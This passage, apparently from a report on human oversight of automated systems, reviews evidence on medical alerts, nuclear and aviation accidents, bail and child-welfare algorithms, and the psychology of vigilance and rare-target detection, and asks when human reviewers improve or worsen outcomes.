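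Results also varied widely between trials. In the most successful quarter, the share of patients receiving recommended care rose by between 10 and 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Small trials reported larger gains than big ones, which may mean that some small trials with disappointing results were never published.

Computerised ordering sharply reduces prescribing errors, according to PSNet. But PSNet attributes this partly to standard doses and the end of illegible handwriting, so alerts explain only part of the reduction. Evidence on serious harm is more limited. PSNet cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to alarms from patient monitors. The newspaper could not count how many patients the same alarms had saved.

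### What happens when doctors cannot click past the alert?

One possible response to doctors dismissing alerts is a hard stop. Brian Strom and colleagues began testing one for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. They randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to get either the new alert or the usual phone call from a pharmacist. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial and its unexpected end.

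The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A doctor could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The hospitals' ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

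In one sense, the hard stop worked. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the occasions when an alert would have appeared in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though some of it remained at the end.

After six months, the same ethics board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The alert had appeared for only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says none of the four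 was harmed.

If a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed, the researchers would have counted that as the desired response. The trial showed that false stops caused harm, but the researchers did not count how many bleeds the alert prevented. Without that count, the formula for a reviewer's value is missing the losses that good stops avoided, and nobody can say whether the alert did more good than harm.

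Citigroup's $4 billion hard stop avoids this problem because an order that large from one trader is nearly always a mistake and can wait while someone checks it. Warfarin and this antibiotic are usually a bad combination, but some patients need both, and some need treatment the same day. A hard stop suits actions that are almost never right. For anything else, doctors need a quick way to override it and need to know that they may.

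### Can an alert do harm just by informing?

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that alerted doctors when a patient's blood tests met the criteria for the condition. The pop-up linked to a menu of low-risk tests but gave no advice about individual patients. The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States to alerts or usual care. For patients in usual care, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it.

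The alert changed care slightly. Doctors recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38% and 35%. But patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worsening kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group.

The result was more worrying at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in usual care (8.6%). If the alert had no effect on deaths, a gap this large would be very unlikely in any single comparison (P = 0.003). The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and severity of illness. In the two years before the trial, the death rate among similar patients at these hospitals was also 8.6%.

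Wilson and colleagues suspect that the harm may be real, but they call the finding "hypothesis generating" and warn against blaming it on the hospitals' non-teaching status. They had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they found the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals only in a later analysis. They also looked for a cause, but the deaths were not explained by extra fluids, the number of other alerts, or the type of clinician who saw this one. They speculate that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important care or led them to do something unnecessary.

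The overall death rate is another reason for caution. It was 8.9% in both groups across all six hospitals, so the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals must have been offset at the teaching hospitals. Subtracting the non-teaching figures from the totals gives death rates at the teaching hospitals of about 7.9% with alerts and 9.0% without. That difference could easily be chance, but anyone who takes the harm at face value should also consider that the same alert may have saved lives there. The earlier death rate of 8.6% shows that the usual-care group was typical, but it doesn't show that the alert caused the extra deaths in the other group.

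Later evidence has not shown that these alerts save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, found that they probably do not reduce deaths by as much as 10%. They may slow the progression of the injury, but patients in the alert groups also had more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better results for patients, while the three earlier randomised trials had less favourable results, with possible signs of harm in some groups. Hospitals often introduce alerts alongside other efforts to improve care, so a simple before-and-after comparison may overstate the alert's effect.

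The ethics boards for the 2021 trial let the researchers enrol patients without their consent because they judged that an informational alert was unlikely to affect the patients. Many hospitals had already introduced such alerts without any trial.

### Do fewer, ranked or redirected alerts work better?

Ranking alerts by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same drug-interaction software. One ranked its alerts and made the most severe ones hard stops, while the other showed all alerts the same way. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second.

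Doctors could not override the alerts that had 100% acceptance. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, since doctors at both hospitals could dismiss them. Doctors dismissed most of these at both hospitals, but accepted 29% where the alerts were ranked and 10% where they were not. This was not a randomised trial, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Another approach is to interrupt doctors less often. *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Shah and colleagues, 2006) describes a limited set of alerts used in 31 clinics, where only the more serious ones interrupted the doctor. About 71% of the alerts appeared without interrupting, and doctors accepted 67% of those that did interrupt, which is much higher than the usual acceptance rate. (Poly and colleagues list this study as having a 71% override rate, apparently mistaking the share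 of non-interrupting alerts for the share overridden.) The study did not test whether patients were safer.

The trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled give some further clues about design:

| Feature of the system | Extra gain in recommended care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| User must acknowledge the alert and give a reason for not following it | 4.8 points | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| User can carry out the recommended action from within the alert | 4.4 points | 0.9 to 7.9 |
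| Designers considered alert fatigue | 1.7 points | −3.5 to 6.8 |

These comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the systems might explain the gains. Only 17 of the 122 trials considered alert fatigue, so the last estimate is too uncertain to tell us much. Asking for a reason also has a drawback that the table does not show. The Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason for 38% of alerts, and a doctor who has to justify hundreds of overrides may pick the first item on the menu.

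Making the alert more specific is probably better than making it more insistent. After the kidney trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested an alert for patients with acute kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that among more than 5,000 patients, the alert led doctors to stop such drugs significantly more often. However, patients did better in only one subgroup, and that result needs as much caution as the earlier trial's finding of harm in a different subgroup.

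Hospitals can also send the warning to someone with more time to act on it. At a children's hospital in Cincinnati, pharmacists checked each day for patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys and recommended daily blood tests for those most at risk. Goldstein and colleagues (2016) found that the rate of high-risk drug exposure fell by 38% and the rate of kidney injury linked to these drugs fell by 64%. The study had no control group, so other changes may account for part of the fall. By contrast, the alert in the 2021 trial went only to people who could write orders, not to pharmacists or nurses.

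Redirecting an alert to someone else only helps if that person isn't overwhelmed. The pharmacist in San Francisco had the expertise to catch a 38-fold overdose but approved it. The pharmacists in Cincinnati checked a short list of patients for one kind of danger, and they had a specific recommendation to make when they found it.

Removing alerts is harder than adding them. PSNet describes a programme at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that redesigned alerts and taught primary care doctors to manage them, but achieved only a small reduction in alerts. An alert that doctors always dismiss does little to protect patients, but software developers have been reluctant to delete even weak alerts because they fear being held liable if a patient is later harmed without a warning.

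## When does overruling the machine improve the result?

Doctors are often right to dismiss alerts, and the officers who dismissed NORAD's false missile warnings were right too. But people also overrule machines that are working properly, and in two well-documented accidents they did so for understandable reasons.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on the morning of 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the water that cooled the reactor, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which added around 1,000 gallons a minute. Two and a half minutes after that, an operator,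 Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Frederick thought there was too much water. The operators judged the amount by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and that level was rising. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. The level was rising partly because the water was expanding as it heated up. About a minute after Frederick cut back the pumps, the water in the reactor began to boil, and steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the level kept rising while the reactor was losing water.

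Other clues were easy to misread. A control panel light showed that the power used to open the relief valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. The pipe leading from the valve was very hot, but a small leak had kept it hot for some time. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that no instrument directly showed the water turning into steam. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators in a similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, but nobody had passed new instructions on to the crews.

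The operators had plenty of time to change their minds, but the valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Up to two-thirds of the core was eventually out of the water, and parts of it probably reached at least 3,500°F. Testimony conflicts on who suggested closing a backup valve. Two of the people who may have suggested it, a supplier's representative on the telephone and a supervisor arriving for the next shift, had not taken part in the original diagnosis.

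The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it blamed their training, their procedures and the control room's design for the mistake, and concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner were on course to collide over southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with the other aircraft so that the two crews get opposite instructions. It told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb.

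At almost the same moment, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. In the cockpit recording, transcribed by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, one crew member says "It says climb" and another says "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated the instruction and the crew obeyed. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued a command to climb faster. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

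Pilots normally follow a controller's instructions about altitude, and this controller was urgently warning them about another aircraft. The rules were unclear about what the crew should do. Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, notes that American regulations required pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, while the international rules did not address the question. The German investigators, quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, called the regulations and instructions incomplete and partly contradictory. They also found that the controller's employer had for years tolerated having only one person on duty at night while a colleague rested.

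The controller's plan to send the Tupolev down might have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing's crew were following TCAS, and the controller could not see the TCAS instructions to either crew. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Overruling a machine can therefore be dangerous if somebody else is still relying on it, even when the alternative is sensible.

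A very similar incident had happened over Japan 17 months earlier, when a trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. According to Albright, the pilots saw each other and the two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, missed by 35 feet.

### How do people and machines do on average?

Accidents cannot show how often overruling a machine helps. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives broader evidence, combining 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems tested, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results depend heavily on when people accepted or rejected its advice.

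The combination of person and machine did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but did 0.46 better when the person was the stronger. When people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when deciding whether to stop an action, the average loss was slightly larger, at 0.27.

One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because the researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

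| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. They knew more about birds, and could apparently reject many of the AI's mistakes while accepting its help with birds they did not recognise.

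In the 2024 results, when the AI was stronger than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone but still beat the person alone by 0.74, compared with 0.64 across all the experiments. A better model makes it harder for a person to add anything, but that is different from making the final decision worse, so Wilson and colleagues are wrong to infer from these results that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes.

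There are also signs that the average loss from such pairings can change. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes successful collaboration to drawing out useful answers, checking them for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the same people might not improve on them.

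In the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments reduced the average loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The 0.46 gain found in 2024 when the person was stronger than the AI may not hold for generative AI. That gain was measured against the better of the two, which in this case is the person alone, and in the 2026 analysis people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger.

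Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task looks more promising. Pairs that divided the work did better in the newer analysis, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect.

### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether to release the defendant before trial. In some courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

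The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge would have more rearrests just by releasing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or are rearrested. If only 13 of the 80 defendants whom the algorithm rates safest would have done so, the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm.

That comparison requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers could see from their cases how often such defendants got into trouble. They used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below that score had been released.

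On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, though they might have had other goals, such as sparing certain defendants from jail. The results were similar when the researchers looked at different kinds of misconduct separately.

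The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, in cases that were similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness and signs of mental illness, which was in the report every judge received. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others said they gave more to demographic factors such as race.

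The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

The better judges were ten per cent of 62, or only about six people, and the individual estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, therefore treats the evidence about what makes them better as suggestive. The finding that most judges did worse is much firmer.

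Other studies that Angelova and colleagues cite fit this pattern. Hiring managers who often overruled recommendations ended up with worse hires. Radiologists given an algorithm's predictions did not become more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when their software went wrong. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each case from 1 to 20. The tool marked some of the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip those investigations.

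A fault then made some database searches return zeros, so some of the scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they chose well. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

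Staff could do this without knowing that the software was broken. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the original records, which were still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention that staff had time to inspect those records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

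The hotline study is consistent with the bail study. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was working as designed, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff would follow one that had been given bad data. The hotline study did not show that staff would outperform the tool when it worked. A reviewer might slightly worsen the results of a good tool on most days and still be worth having when it breaks.

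### What does a person need to know to overrule a machine?

The formula for a reviewer's value shows how selective a person has to be. If review itself costs nothing, overruling the machine is worthwhile on average when

h / f > (1 − p)·C / (p·L)

The ratio h / f is how many times more likely a person is to overrule the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. A person who overrules at random has a ratio of 1. The machine is wrong in a share p of cases, C is the loss from a mistaken override, and L is the loss from an uncorrected error. The table shows the ratio a person has to exceed for overruling to improve the result.

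| Machine's error rate | If both mistakes cost the same | If an uncorrected error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 |

Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, and a reviewer notices a warning sign in half of those but also in 2% of the cases where the machine is right. Although the sign is 25 times as common when the machine is wrong, a reviewer who overruled the machine whenever the sign appeared would correct 50 errors and create 198 new ones in 10,000 cases. This would improve the overall result if a missed error did ten times as much harm as a new one, but worsen it if both did equal harm.

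Overruling the machine improves the result only if the person has relevant information that the machine lacks or has misused, and can tell which cases it applies to. If the machine makes the best possible use of everything the person can see, the person has no way to pick out its mistakes. Angelova and colleagues call information that only the person has "private information".

The hotline staff met both parts of this condition, because the correct records showed them which families' scores were wrong. Most of the bail judges met only the first, because they had extra information but could not separate the useful parts from the noise. At Three Mile Island, the operators had an extra reading, the pressuriser level, but misunderstood it. At Überlingen, the machine had crucial information that the controller lacked, namely the coordinated instructions TCAS had given the two aircraft.

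People who have useful knowledge but don't know when to trust it can still contribute if somebody combines their judgements with the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Groups containing both were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors that partly cancelled out. Nobody in such a group has to decide when to overrule the machine, but each member has to reach a separate judgement first, which takes time.

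### Does this apply to fast decisions?

The condition should apply at any speed, but the measured results come mostly from slower decisions. The hotline staff could search a database before choosing. The bail hearings typically lasted less than five minutes, but the judges generally decided beforehand from a written report. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute and no way to look up which TCAS instruction the Boeing had received. In a fast system, private information is useful only if the person already knows it or can see it at a glance.

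*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research finding that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. Time pressure would therefore prevent some good overrides as well as some bad ones. This could improve the average result when the machine is usually right, but also make the person less useful in the rare cases they are there to catch.

In one respect, the bail study may understate how much reviewers can help in fast systems. Judges have to predict what somebody will do months later, which nobody can do reliably. A reviewer of a fast system often has to judge something in the present, such as whether a radar track is really a missile or whether a command will delete the wrong folder. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between these two tasks, prediction and diagnosis. With the right display, a reviewer could know the answer to a diagnostic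 question.

Human reviewers probably help more in experiments than they would with a reliable system, because the AI in experiments makes more errors. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong 27% of the time, so participants did not need to be very selective about when to overrule it. If it had been wrong once in 1,000 photographs, the same people would probably have made the results worse by overruling it.

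Aviation authorities have settled in advance whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when the two conflict. The German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, said that the design of TCAS allowed pilots only one response to its instruction, which was to follow it. International rules now require pilots to do so even if a controller disagrees, unless it would endanger the aircraft. That exception lets pilots act on information TCAS may lack, such as that the aircraft is too damaged to climb.

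## Why do reviewers miss the rare case that matters?

A reviewer of a reliable system may approve hundreds of harmless actions in a row and then approve a harmful one. Psychologists have studied four possible reasons: attention fades during a long watch, people miss more targets when targets are rare, they rely on the machine to notice problems, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The evidence is strongest for the effect of rarity. This effect is also the hardest to blame on carelessness, because approving nearly everything can be sensible when harm is very rare.

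### Does attention fade during a long watch?

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more signals as their flights went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. In his Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

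Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. A half-hour break fully restored accuracy. Later experiments found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks.

Two changes could produce this decline. People might lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a target from everything else. Or they might adopt a stricter threshold, requiring more evidence before they report anything, which also reduces false alarms.

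Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of argument about whether people detect fewer targets over time because their threshold for reporting one becomes stricter or because they become less sensitive. Studies up to the 1970s consistently found a stricter threshold, which often accounted for the whole decline. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found that sensitivity also fell in most conditions. But participants in these experiments raise very few false alarms to begin with. If false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter threshold can only reduce the number of targets participants report, and the standard calculation wrongly counts this as lost sensitivity.

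Thomson and colleagues tested this by adding items that closely resembled the targets, which led people to make more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and the lookalikes, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter threshold remained. Klein and Feltmate accept the criticism but think that ruling out lost sensitivity in every task goes too far. Some newer analyses point instead to lapses, in which people briefly stop responding to anything, however obvious.

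People may become stricter partly because they learn how rare the targets are. Experimenters usually give participants a short practice session with frequent targets, so participants start by expecting too many. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that found strong support for the idea that people then adjust how often they report a target to match how often targets appear.

The decrement may also matter less at work than in Mackworth's laboratory. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the decrement was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He complained that it was "more presumed than established", because most studies gave participants little practice and did not measure how well they could detect the signals when fresh.

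*The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) used a more realistic task, in which 48 students monitored a simulated air traffic radar for two hours. Occasionally an aircraft's altitude changed to 999 for up to a minute, which stood for a malfunction that the computer had not detected. The students missed one of the 1,920 malfunctions. Those watching four or eight aircraft responded as quickly at the end as at the start. Those watching 16 took 7.6 seconds on average to respond and became slower over the session, mainly because their longest delays grew longer.

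These students had a minute to respond and saw a malfunction every three minutes. A reviewer with ten seconds might have missed some of the same signals, and a reviewer of a reliable system might wait weeks for the first malfunction.

### Why do people miss rare targets?

Rarity causes misses even when people can look for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images in a simulated baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

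*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. People set a much stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare (a difference of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

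Most of those experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than many real dangers do. An airport-screening game included rarer ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

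In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

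A stricter threshold probably explains only part of this gap. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. In the standard model of signal detection, a threshold change large enough to produce that difference would have raised the share of missed cancers from 12% to only about 17%. The radiologists may also have stopped searching sooner when they expected to find nothing, which Caruso and colleagues treat as a separate threshold for quitting. The clinic itself may also have made the task harder. Evans and colleagues could not vary how common cancer was within the same setting, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half their patients had cancer.

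The laboratory results also have other explanations. Some misses happen because people who have pressed "no target" many times press it again too quickly. People caught many of these mistakes when researchers let them correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. But the rare targets in that experiment appeared in 10% of searches, and people might behave differently when targets are much rarer.

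Feedback can strengthen the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, rarity had its usual effect only when people received feedback. Without feedback, people sorting objects into categories sometimes show the opposite effect and count more borderline cases as the rare kind. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem for reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right. But radiologists seldom get immediate feedback either, and those in the mammogram study still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

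### When is it rational to approve almost everything?

A calculation shows why a stricter threshold can make sense. Suppose the evidence a reviewer sees about each action amounts to a score for how dangerous it looks. Scores for harmless actions average 0, and scores for harmful ones average 2. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 2.

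A neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages, at 1. A reviewer who stops every action that scores above 1 catches 84% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 16% of the harmless ones.

The best threshold also depends on how common harm is and what each mistake costs. With p, L and C as before (the base rate, the loss from a harmful action that goes through and the cost of a false stop), the threshold that minimises the total cost is

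threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = (1 − p)·C / (p·L)

The number β is the same break-even ratio as for overruling a machine. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is again 999. The best threshold is then 4.45, and a reviewer using it catches only 0.7% of harmful actions.

In a million actions, this reviewer would catch seven of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly stop about four harmless ones, making 997 mistakes. Someone who approved everything would make 1,000. A reviewer with the neutral threshold would make almost 159,000, nearly all of them false stops. So if all mistakes count equally, even the best possible review is barely better than none.

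The answer changes when a miss costs more than a false stop:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false stop | Best threshold | Catch rate | False stops per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.004 |
| 10 times as much | 3.30 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 times as much | 2.15 | 44% | 16 |
| 999 times as much | 1.00 | 84% | 159 |

When a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral threshold is best again. But the reviewer then has to stop about 160 of every 1,000 actions to catch, on average, less than one harmful action.

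An organisation may want its reviewers to behave as in the last row of this table and still give them reasons to behave as in the first. Colleagues complain about false stops the same day, whereas a missed harm may never be discovered, or may fall on somebody else. Approving nearly everything is rational for a reviewer in that position. Telling the reviewer to concentrate does not change how rare harm is or who bears the consequences of each mistake.

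Better evidence would help much more. If a clearer display doubled d′ to 4, a reviewer using the best threshold would catch 61% of harmful actions and wrongly stop about one action in 10,000, even if a miss and a false stop counted as equally bad. Concentrating can also raise d′, but only if the reviewer has been overlooking useful evidence.

The model predicts that a strict but attentive reviewer will miss ambiguous dangers but still catch unmistakable ones. This fits the radar experiment, in which students caught nearly every 999, but not the San Francisco overdose, which hospital staff let through even though the danger was unmistakable.

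### What happens when people rely on the machine to notice?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

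Kahn and colleagues give everyday examples of both. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot that he had driven past exits "because I was immersed in emails or calls". The UK Post Office prosecuted 736 of its branch managers for theft and fraud because it trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated the two errors in a 1999 experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simple simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and the others had only the gauges. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

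The aid sometimes failed to report a problem that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed 41% of these problems, compared with 3% for students without it. At other times, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the wrong advice 65% of the time.

The result for omissions is more convincing than the one for wrong advice, because both groups faced the same problems and only one had the aid. The study could not make that comparison for wrong advice, since only the students with the aid received any. Students in a simulator also had little to lose by trusting the aid.

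Later results for commission errors vary widely. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, only about a fifth of participants followed an aid's wrong diagnosis of a fault in a simulated life-support system. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County also resisted many of their software's wrong scores.

A more basic objection is that relying on a good machine may not be a bias. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone who seldom checks a reliable machine may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss the occasional failure. To show a bias, an experiment has to establish how often people should have checked and find that they checked less, so counting their mistakes only when the machine fails is not enough. The objection has less force in Skitka's experiment, where the correct gauges were in front of the students, but it still has some because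 they had other tasks and a reason to save effort.

### Does relying on automation erode skill?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice at controlling the plant by hand, and gradually loses the skill and the feel for how the plant behaves. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal operation. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and add that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skills to check its work.

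Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they have skills that their successors will lack. Early studies of human oversight, such as the Allegheny County hotline study, may therefore make oversight look better than it will be ten years later.

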